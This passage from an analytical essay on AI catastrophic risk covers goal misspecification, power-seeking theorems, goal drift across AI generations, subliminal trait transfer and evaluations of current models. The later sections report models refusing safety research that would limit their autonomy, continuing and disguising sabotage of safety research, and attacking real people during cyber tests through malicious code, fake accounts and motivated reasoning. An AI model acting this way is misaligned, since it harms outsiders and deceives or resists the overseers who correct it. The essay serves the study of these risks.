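A weak optimizer that can move only one unit reduces the value people started with by about 0.5%, while a strong one that moves everything reduces it by 29%. Both have the same flaw in their motivation, so the difference in loss comes from their capability. Nearly two-thirds of the 29% loss comes from moving the last unit, because B matters most to people when they have little of it left.

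The machine can also seem helpful for a long time. If it starts with 1 unit of A and 9 of B, which people value at 4.00, moving the first four units from B to A raises the value to 4.47. People become worse off than at the start only after it has moved more than eight. Anyone who judged the machine by its first few moves would have good reason to approve of its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar pattern in a model of a website that ranks content by advertising revenue and quality of engagement but ignores diversity and community wellbeing. Total value rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

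In the example with A and B, the loss is limited because B can't go below zero. If B were something people can't live without, it would make more sense to multiply A and B than to add their square roots. The value would then go from 25 to 24 after one unit and to 0 after five.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the exact condition under which pursuing any incomplete goal will eventually push value below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. The condition is that, for each level of value, the possible worlds at least that good form a compact set, one that is closed and doesn't stretch to infinity. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, but don't always.

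The theorem doesn't apply if the machine can leave everything outside its goal unchanged, since any progress towards the goal is then a real gain. It also doesn't apply if people keep updating the goal. Suppose the machine doesn't waste resources, and its goal always covers the features people currently care about most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that each short period of work then makes things better, as long as the machine doesn't change the world faster than people can react and doesn't stop them from changing its goal. An intelligence explosion puts the last two conditions at risk, because a far more capable machine would probably work much faster, and most goals would give it a reason to resist changes to them.

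### How wrong does the goal have to be?

The theorem is about goals that give no weight to something people value. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that most misalignment may be much milder. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody should expect it to end civilization. A disaster would require a machine that cared far too little about human disempowerment, or valued something else so much that it could easily outweigh the harm.

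We can test this with the example of A and B. The table shows what happens when a strong optimizer gives B some weight and can divide the 10 units in any way.

| What the machine maximizes | A | B | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| √A + √B | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| √A + 0.9√B | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.47 |
| √A + 0.5√B | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| A + 0.9B | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| √A | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Thorstad is right about the second row. A machine that undervalues B by 10% does people almost no harm, however capable it is. But the fourth machine also undervalues B by only 10%, and it does as much damage as one that gives B no value. Its goal has no diminishing returns, so it always chooses one more unit of A. The size of an error in the goal is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which also depends on whether the machine values each extra unit of a thing less as it gets more.

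Thorstad doubts that training will produce errors as serious as the argument requires. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone tumours so that it can test millions of untried compounds. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, its response rejected the plan as unnecessary harm. Older examples of badly chosen rewards mostly involve very simple systems. In one, a simulated gardener that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head, whereas a language model can explain why that doesn't keep the tomatoes watered.

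MIRI replies that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes. This seems right, given the previous section's evidence of models whose behavior didn't match their stated values. Still, Thorstad's test weakens the story of a machine that destroys the world by taking an instruction literally, because a system that understands what an instruction leaves out can at least allow for it, if it is motivated to.

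Even if Thorstad is right, his objection doesn't count against the claim that a superintelligence's goals would decide the outcome. He expects future systems to behave well because they will have learned decent values, so on his view, too, the result depends on what they value. He and MIRI disagree about which values training will produce.

### Will people get the goals right in time?

*Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, argues that developers' good intentions help only if they can foresee what a system will do. This is a reply to the objection that people build AI systems and so might simply build safe ones, especially since a catastrophe would be bad for business. Goal misgeneralization, as in the maze with keys and chests, makes a system's behavior harder to foresee. A system might also behave well during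 development because it expects good behavior to get it released. And some developers may not take the danger seriously, or may cut corners to beat a competitor.

Developers would have more chance to learn from their mistakes if capability rose gradually. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *The problem* argued against MIRI that if roughly human-level systems exist for three years before vastly superhuman ones, people can study the earlier systems and use them for safety research. The critic thought this gap would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

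Yudkowsky answered by comparing AI to a dragon that grows up in a city. Whether it takes a day or a decade to grow, people must eventually rely on what they learned from the harmless baby to handle an adult that could burn the city down, and they can't learn from a failure at that point. Suppose that two dozen things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one. If developers see early signs of twelve and correctly imagine six more, they still won't have anticipated the other six.

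The critic agreed that the two stages differ, but pointed out that many things work in untested conditions. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that safety methods will probably fail, Yudkowsky would have to identify a change that makes them fail. The most plausible candidate is a system that hides its aims until it is strong enough to act on them, because developers could then learn very little from its good behaviour at the safe stage. The critic accepted that this case is frightening, but saw no particular reason for methods that prevent scheming to suddenly stop working when a takeover becomes possible.

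A slower intelligence explosion gives people more chances to correct AI systems' goals, but those chances are less useful if the systems are dishonest in the meantime. Whether they are honest depends partly on their motivation.

### Could it get what it aims at?

Bales and colleagues describe three ways in which AI systems might gain enough power to overcome human resistance. A superintelligence could be much better than people at persuasion, finance and military technology. Large numbers of less capable systems could cooperate, since software is easy to copy. Or people could voluntarily hand over power because the systems are useful, for example by giving AI control of military drones. None of these routes requires the systems to be conscious or to have a single general quality called intelligence.

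All three premises depend on circumstances. If many systems with different goals limit one another, or if law and trade constrain them, none may achieve most of its goals, in which case the first premise fails. The claim that a superintelligence's goals decide the outcome is strongest for a single dominant system, or for many that share the same goals.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

A superintelligence might be able to take over and have no wish to. Instrumental convergence suggests that most goals would give it a reason, since power helps with nearly everything. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into theorems. Their agent moves between a limited number of states, each of which gives it some reward, and it always follows the best possible plan. They define the power of a state *s* as

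power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V*(*s*) is the most reward that an agent starting in *s* can collect over time. R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* at the start, which the agent can't affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of a reward's value remains after each step of delay. The average covers many possible goals, so a state has high power if an agent there could do well at a wide range of them.

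Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average reward. If it can move to a second state and stay in whichever has the higher reward, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

Turner and colleagues then ask what an agent would do under "most" goals. They take any set of rewards and shuffle which state gets which. Suppose an agent that cares only about the long run can end up in any of 100 states, one of which is shutdown. If all the rewards are different, shutdown gets the highest reward in only 1% of the shuffles, so the best plan in the other 99% is to avoid it. The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man, where staying alive is best under most goals, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

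Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only perfect plans in fully visible worlds with a finite number of states, and that trained systems are rarely perfect. The more powerful option also isn't always best for most goals. In one of their examples, the path to the more powerful state is the best choice for only a third of randomly drawn goals. They don't claim to have proved that a superintelligence would seek power, or to know when seeking it takes power away from others. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the requirement of perfect planning and covers many kinds of decision-maker that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting such as the goal.

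Thorstad makes three objections to using the original theorems as an argument for catastrophe. One is that avoiding shutdown is much less extreme than permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

His next objection is that the result depends on how we count states. We could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the rest of the world has 99, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 91% of shuffles, so most goals now favour going there. Nobody would conclude that Dreamland solves the problem of AI safety. A sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. But if we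 can't trust the count here, we also can't trust it as evidence that most goals favour avoiding shutdown.

Finally, Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its own goals, not on shuffled versions of them. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour a crime, but that doesn't mean they helped her by luck. I think these objections show that we can't infer the probability of a takeover from the theorems.

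 They leave open whether power would attract a superintelligence for some other reason.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability, but assumes almost nothing about its goals. He finds that we can't always say which of two positions gives an agent more power. For example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes might have to choose between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

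| The agent | Chance of a good outcome if it can rule one out | Chance of a good outcome if it can favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes are good) | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please (one outcome is good) | 11% | 25% |

The two agents want different kinds of power, so we can't predict their choices without knowing something about their goals. But an agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so it couldn't do better in any other position, whatever it wants. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. This result doesn't depend on counting states or shuffling rewards, but it applies only to agents with a good chance of gaining such power. Where many powerful agents compete and grabbing power is risky, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

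Tarsney's result fits the claim about outcome well, because a superintelligence might have that chance. But it doesn't answer Thorstad's point about the bank. Tarsney acknowledges that an agent might be averse to seeking power, and that one whose prospects are already very good has less reason to seek it.

### Machines that don't maximize

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a machine that never stops early, and Tarsney models one that always picks the option with the highest expected utility, but real systems may do neither. The usual argument that advanced systems will become maximizers, which Bales and colleagues discuss, is that others could exploit them if they didn't. For example, an agent whose preferences form a cycle might pay a small fee for each swap and end up where it began, with less money. Critics reply that an agent could avoid exploitation without maximizing expected utility,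 for instance by refusing any trade that would complete the cycle.

Even a perfect maximizer can have a limited goal. If that goal is to have at least 8 units of A, the machine can take 3 units from B and stop, which leaves people with 4.24 instead of 3.16. So the danger comes less from maximizing than from goals that the machine can never fully satisfy.

Motivation, in the broad sense, includes stable tendencies such as stopping before a goal is pushed to extremes. If today's systems are safer because they have this tendency, that supports the claim that motivation decides the outcome. The tendency would also be easier for developers to aim for than a complete list of what people value.

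Commercial pressure works against this restraint, since customers want agents that persist with long and difficult tasks. Bales and colleagues note that developers might give systems goals deliberately for this reason, or that goals might emerge when developers train systems on complex tasks. Restraint in each machine may also not be enough if there are many machines. Starting from an even split, five machines that each moved one unit from B to A and then stopped would leave people with 3.16, the same as a single maximizer would.

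## Do goals survive repeated self-improvement?

If a superintelligence's goals determine how an intelligence explosion turns out, the goals of the last few generations of machines matter most. People will probably build only the first few generations, so the goals they choose affect the outcome only if each generation passes them on to the next.

If that inheritance fails, the claim about outcome could still be true, because the last generation's goals would decide what happened. But people would have lost their main way of influencing those goals. A developer could spend years giving the first system good goals, and that work might have very little effect on the system a hundred generations later.

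### How goals could pass from one generation to the next

Chalmers gives a reason to expect AI systems to pass on their values without anyone supervising the process. A system that values scientific progress has a reason to build successors that value it too, since they will bring about more of it, and those successors have the same reason when they build their own.

People's control over the first system's goals depends on how they create it. If the system is an enhanced human or a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, Chalmers expects it to keep the basic values of the person it came from, though less basic values might change. For example, a simulated person who values self-preservation might come to care more about other simulated people than about biological ones. Designers who program a system directly can sometimes specify its goals. If it learns or evolves instead, they control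 only the starting point and the process. Chalmers finds evolution especially worrying, because systems that succeeded by reproducing are unlikely to defer to another species.

Even a system that wants successors with its own values may not produce them. Another value may take priority. In a crisis, for example, saving the world might require building a powerful successor before there is time to get the successor's values right. The system might also make a mistake, such as training a successor that misgeneralizes its goal. Chalmers thinks a single powerful system with the wrong values, anywhere in the chain, would be enough for disaster.

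### The arithmetic of drift

Suppose each generation passes on its goals intact with probability *p*. If failures are independent and lost goals never come back, the chance that the original goals survive *n* generations is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99 and 100 generations, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If somebody corrects nine errors in ten, the risk at each step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of survival rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

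| Risk of losing the goals at each step | After 10 generations | After 49 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.6% | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |

It takes 49 improvements of 10% each to pass a hundred times the human level, which is why the table has a column for 49 generations. If each machine were twice as capable as its maker, seven generations would be enough. Seven steps with a risk of nearly 7% each give the same 61% chance that the goals survive as 49 steps with a risk of 1% each. Fewer, larger steps are therefore safer only if a doubling is less than about seven times as risky as a 10% improvement, and Salib's argument about drastic changes gives some reason to doubt that the risk is that low.

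The failures may not be independent. Suppose the 1% risk reflects uncertainty about a method that either works every time or fails on first use. The goals then have a 99% chance of surviving however many generations follow. But a shared cause can make correction less useful. If the system that checks a successor overlooks the same kinds of error as the system that built it, the one error in ten that it misses may keep recurring.

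People might also restore lost goals. If each generation had a 1% chance of losing the right goals, and people had a 10% chance of restoring them in each later generation, the chance that the right goals were in place would settle at 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, instead of falling towards zero. This works only if the faulty generation does no permanent damage and allows people to correct it, which becomes less likely as the systems grow more powerful.

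Further improvement doesn't necessarily remove a flaw. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with a system that can rewrite both its working instructions and its procedure for improving them. Some of its test tasks used security certificates that no outside authority had vouched for. In response, the system added a permanent instruction to skip the check that a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests.

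Finally, a goal can weaken gradually. If each generation keeps 99% of the strength of a commitment, about 37% will remain after 100 generations. Someone who compared each system only with its predecessor would find a 1% change every time and might never become concerned. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for keeping self-improving systems aligned, therefore measures each version against the first.

### Slowing the explosion down

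Chalmers proposes a way to gain time for careful checks. Designers would make the first human-level systems strongly averse to creating further systems. People could then study these systems before deciding whether to go on. If satisfied, they would create related systems that could build more intelligent ones, which would at first have the same aversion. Chalmers calls this a "cautious intelligence explosion". He thinks it could slow the process significantly and improve the odds of a good outcome, though he considers it very far from foolproof.

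This proposal deliberately installs a motivational defeater, an aversion to creating successors, and removes it one step at a time. If the pauses let people catch more errors, they move the process down the rows of the table. But each generation has to inherit the aversion like any other goal, so it could weaken as the systems' goals drift, and the explosion could speed up just when that drift had started. People would also check the motivations of systems that don't want successors and then rely on related systems that do, whose motivations would differ from the ones checked. A competitor who didn't want to wait could leave the aversion out.

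### Can a machine prove that its successor is trustworthy?

Some researchers wanted more certainty than checking can provide. If a machine modified itself a billion times, each change could carry only about a one in ten billion risk of altering its goals for it to have a 90% chance of keeping them. No realistic amount of testing could establish such a low risk, but a mathematical proof might. Chalmers describes the ideal, which Yudkowsky had advocated, as "provably friendly AI". People could prove that such a system will always have certain benign values, and that every system it builds will have them too. Chalmers thought it optimistic to expect the first advanced AI to be provably friendly, but still thought the ideal worth aiming for.

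Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, ran into a logical obstacle. They modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In a simple version, an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule:

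1. The successor will be more intelligent, so the agent can't work out in advance everything it will do. The agent knows only that the successor will act on proofs.
2. The agent therefore has to prove that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
3. As LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains, the two agents share the same axioms, the starting assumptions of their proofs. So the agent has to prove that proofs from its own axioms are reliable.
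4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents this. In a system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, "if this statement is provable, it is true" is itself provable only for statements that the system can already prove.

If the agent could prove the general claim in step 2, it could therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones, and its proofs would be worthless. The agent could trust a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation could then prove less than the one before, even though the goal is to build more intelligent machines.

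The successor may be trustworthy despite the obstacle. All its proofs may be correct, even though the agent can't establish this from its own axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the problem, but considered it only partly solved.

Later work considered agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to such agents, although he didn't show that they would preserve themselves. The paper sketches basic results showing self-preservation for agents that maximize expected utility. It concentrates on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making its observations.

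An agent that only needs to be 99% confident in its successor doesn't have to prove that its own reasoning is infallible. But without proof, the risk that its goals will change accumulates over generations. If the actual risk is 1% at each step, the goals have only a 37% chance of lasting 100 generations. Even a perfect proof that the goals would last wouldn't show that they were worth preserving.

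To find out whether a language model's tendencies survive, researchers have to train another model on its output and examine the result. Current models don't choose their actions by proving them safe, and nobody can state their goals precisely enough to prove anything about them.

### What models inherit from other models

Developers increasingta train language models on text that other models wrote. In a 2025 study, Cloud and colleagues found that a model trained this way can pick up traits of the model that wrote the text, even when the text has nothing to do with those traits. They called this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers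 and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student may then name cats.

Cloud and colleagues gave a partial mathematical explanation. If a teacher model and a student model start with the same internal settings, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data can't make the student worse on the objective the teacher was trained on. A student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers can therefore pick up some of its other habits.

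In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits that matter more for safety than a fondness for cats. In one experiment, the teacher played chess games it could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the positions on the board. The researchers altered its internal activity so that it tried to cheat in nearly every game. Its students trained only on number sequences, but they cheated much more often than the original model.

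| Trait | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to cheat at chess | 10.9% of games in the original model | 58.3% | Nearly all games |
| Answering in French if the request contains a female name | 0% with male names | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Counting the letters in a text correctly | 27.3% in the original model | 59.8% | 95.2% |

Training on numbers alone was not enough to cause the cheating. When the teacher was the original model, or a copy whose internal activity the researchers had altered at random, the students tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games. In the second row, the student inherited both a tendency and the condition that triggers it, even though its training data contained neither names nor French. This is also worrying, because a tester who never used a female name would miss the tendency. In the third row, the student inherited a skill, so this kind of training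 can pass on both capability and motivation.

All the students fell short of their teachers, and the method needs favourable conditions. In the chess experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next pieces of text, which carry more information than the text alone. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass the letter-counting skill to a model from a different developer, that model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer between different models is possible if the training questions cover a broad enough range of subjects.

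Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments it appeared when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged, but disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

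This fragility makes bad tendencies less likely to spread unnoticed, but it also means that developers can't count on good ones being inherited without effort. A developer that builds its next model from scratch may lose both the good tendencies and the bad.

Inheritance can also be inexact. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference similar to the teacher's but not the same. A small difference hardly matters in a preference for an animal, but it could matter a great deal in a goal that a powerful system will pursue as far as it can.

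### What happens over many generations

Most of these experiments stop after one step. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran ten. They trained a model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on number sequences generated by the owl-preferring model, then trained another fresh copy on numbers from that copy, and so on. They ran three separate chains and asked every model the same 20 questions about choosing an animal.

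The first model mentioned owls in every answer, while the original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and to 21.1% by the tenth. The decline also slowed. After that first drop, each generation's rate was about 86% of the previous one's up to the fifth generation, and about 93% after that. If the 86% ratio had continued, only about 14% of the tenth generation's answers would have mentioned owls, so assuming constant drift would have been too pessimistic in this case.

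But the trait also became harder to see. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, although a measurement of their internal activity still detected the trait on every question. The researchers then took the difference in internal activity between a tenth-generation model and the original, and added it to the original. The original model began to mention owls, even without the system prompt. So someone who checks only a model's behaviour could conclude that a tendency has disappeared when it is still present in the model's internal activity. The researchers chose two of the three chains because their first models produced plenty of usable numbers, so the exact rates may not be typical.

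Traits can grow stronger or weaker when new models are repeatedly trained on their predecessors' writing. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this with models given one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and cynicism about human nature. When every round started from the original model, the traits mostly faded or held steady. In one group of 270 trials, only 12 showed clear growth. Growth usually came with a loss of coherence; one extremely optimistic model, for example, eventually produced almost nothing but lucky emojis.

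The result changed when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model, teaching it each time to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. Traits then grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, and often with less loss of coherence. A machine that keeps modifying itself is more like this second case. Its goals could fade, but a minor tendency could also grow with each change until it displaces the others.

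Commercial models' priorities also change between versions. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compared how older and newer versions in six model families rank five values. Equity gained weight in five families and safety in four, while autonomy lost weight in five and honesty in four. Developers may have intended some of these changes, so they aren't necessarily drift. But they suggest that a new version doesn't automatically keep its predecessor's priorities, even when people control every step.

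### Models that edit their own principles

A system might also change its goals deliberately, as Loosemore's self-editing machine does. In *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, Ramez Naam (2026) tried a modest version of this by letting several AI models edit the documents that define their guiding principles. Every model added rules to make itself more honest and to protect people more diligently from harm. Each also gave the wellbeing of users and society more weight than that of the company that created it.

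A model that made the last change would become less aligned with the company that built it and more aligned with people in general, so the company would see the change as drift even if most other people welcomed it. The example also counts against the idea that a system's goals can only change for the worse.

The test was informal, and Naam, a computer scientist, investor and science fiction writer, published it in his own newsletter. He has also taken a side in the debate. In an interview he republished as *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), he argues for spreading AI widely and regards concentrated power as the greatest risk. That doesn't make his result wrong, but it would be more convincing if researchers with different views repeated the test under controlled conditions and found the same thing.

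A more basic limit is that editing a model's written principles changes behaviour only if the model follows them when it reads them, or if a developer uses them in training and the training works. Developers also train models to speak well of honesty and of protecting people, so a model asked to improve its principles might add such rules whatever its own tendencies were. A stronger test would be to train a new model on each edited document, measure what it did when honesty put it at a disadvantage, and then have that model make the next round of edits.

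The purpose of the edits probably matters too. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents run farms and trade with each other. Each agent follows a short list of principles, such as returning at least half of the beer it produces to humans, and revises the list after every round based on what happened. When the agents revised repeatedly to improve their performance, they could weaken principles that protected humans, merge them with goals about growth, or replace them with more useful farming tips. Because the list had a length limit, keeping a promise to share beer left less room for advice on how to make more of it. An intelligence explosion would put goals under similar pressure, because each revision would be meant to make the next system more capable.

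## What do tests of current AI models show about motivation and ability?

People can correct a system's goals between generations only if they know what those goals are. Nobody can yet read goals reliably from a model's internal settings, so evaluators mostly infer them from behaviour. They put models in situations where misconduct is possible and count how often it happens.

### Measuring ability and inclination

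In a capability test, the evaluator asks for the model's best performance on a task, so one success shows that the model can do it. In a propensity test, the evaluator checks whether the model takes an opportunity that nobody asked it to take. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers testing propensity a significantly harder scientific problem.

Good behaviour in tests proves less than bad behaviour. If a model behaves well in all 300 of 300 independent trials, its true rate of misconduct could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a company that gave it 100,000 similar tasks could face about 1,000 incidents.

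Misconduct also takes ability as well as inclination. Suppose a model is able to carry out a deception in a fraction *a* of cases, and does so in a fraction *p* of the cases where it is able. The evaluator sees only the product:

observed rate = *a* × *p*

A deception rate of 30% could come from a model that can always deceive but only sometimes does, or from one that deceives whenever it can but usually can't. Greater ability would push the second model's rate towards 100% without any change in its motivation.

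Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran into this problem when testing for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it is supposed to serve. In one setting, the testers gave a model a goal, such as spreading renewable energy, and told it that nothing else mattered. They hoped this would override the model's own propensities, so that the test would measure only its ability to scheme. But as Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* explains, one model might score 70% and another 30% purely because their propensities differ. Only one setting measures propensity cleanly. In that setting, the testers supply no goal and check whether the model sandbags (deliberately does badly on a test) to avoid losing some of its knowledge.

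A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises one test in ten, evaluators will see misconduct in 18% of runs. If it recognises nine in ten, they will see misconduct in 2%. A later model could therefore look nine times safer only because it had become more capable of recognising tests.

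Recognizing that a scenario is artificial can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may see no harm in attacking them. Evaluators therefore distinguish evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that someone is testing its conduct, from simulation awareness, its suspicion that the people and computers it deals with aren't real.

### Do models undermine safety research?

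Sabotage by AI research assistants is especially relevant to an intelligence explosion because a model that helps build its successor could interfere with the successor's goals. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for such interference in four models, including GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model worked as an assistant inside a simulated AI company, while a second model played the staff and produced the results of the assistant's actions. The scenarios varied in the purpose and method of the research, whether the assistant worked alone, and whether the research would change the assistant itself.

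An automated grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but people who checked a sample found only false alarms. Two of the models often refused openly to help, and they tended to object to research that would reduce models' autonomy or contribute directly to their own training or deployment. Salib's argument predicts something like this reluctance, although these models refused safety research in particular.

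In a second study, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the two newest models almost never refused. UK AISI counts this as an improvement. The change also shows that a motivational defeater can disappear between one version of a model and the next.

The second study used 297 scenarios and again found no model that started sabotaging research without prompting. UK AISI then added a harder test. It gave each model a task history containing the reasoning and first actions of a sabotage attempt, and checked whether the model would correct the problem or continue.

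| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

When Mythos Preview continued a task history that included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Few models will encounter such a history by chance, but one could if a company has it take over another model's unfinished work. The result suggests that a model's behavior depends partly on what has already happened in the task.

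The absence of spontaneous sabotage is less reassuring if the models recognised the test. Souly and colleagues measured this by counting how often models mentioned being tested, and by asking them which of two records came from an evaluation. On ordinary programming tasks, the models could barely tell simulated work from real work, and the best of them was right 62% of the time. But the sabotage scenarios still looked like tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before acting, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. In the second study, every model could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. Better simulation may not solve this, because a model that knows what work companies normally give it has good reason to be wary when it suddenly gets a chance to undermine safety research.

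### An attack on a real person

In July 2026, models that UK AISI was testing took action against real people on the internet. The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a simulated network to retrieve hidden data. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet.

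UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unauthorised actions against outsiders, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

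The code never got into the project, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", while UK AISI accepted that its own test design had partly enabled it.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, the incident would mainly show a lack of ability. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, removed its misleading wording, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no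 part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the attack.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside its task. With all 16, it still continued attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25. It therefore responded much more to an instruction than to information about who would get hurt.

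Most of the other models tested this way also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between the models' answers and their actions in just three models.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often cited a file in the project that gives instructions to AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such files. Sometimes it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call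 this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to complete the task.

Anthropic had already found the same tendency in a separate group of incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic at first accepted the model's stated belief that everything was simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the task, and they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

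The copies were the same model as the original, so that comparison holds capability fixed. The difference came from the situation. The most likely explanation is that only the original had an unfinished task, which reaching the correct conclusion would have interrupted.

In another of these incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack because the company shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue, whereas Mythos 5 stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. The same kind of harm can therefore come from different tendencies, and a fix for one might not work on another.

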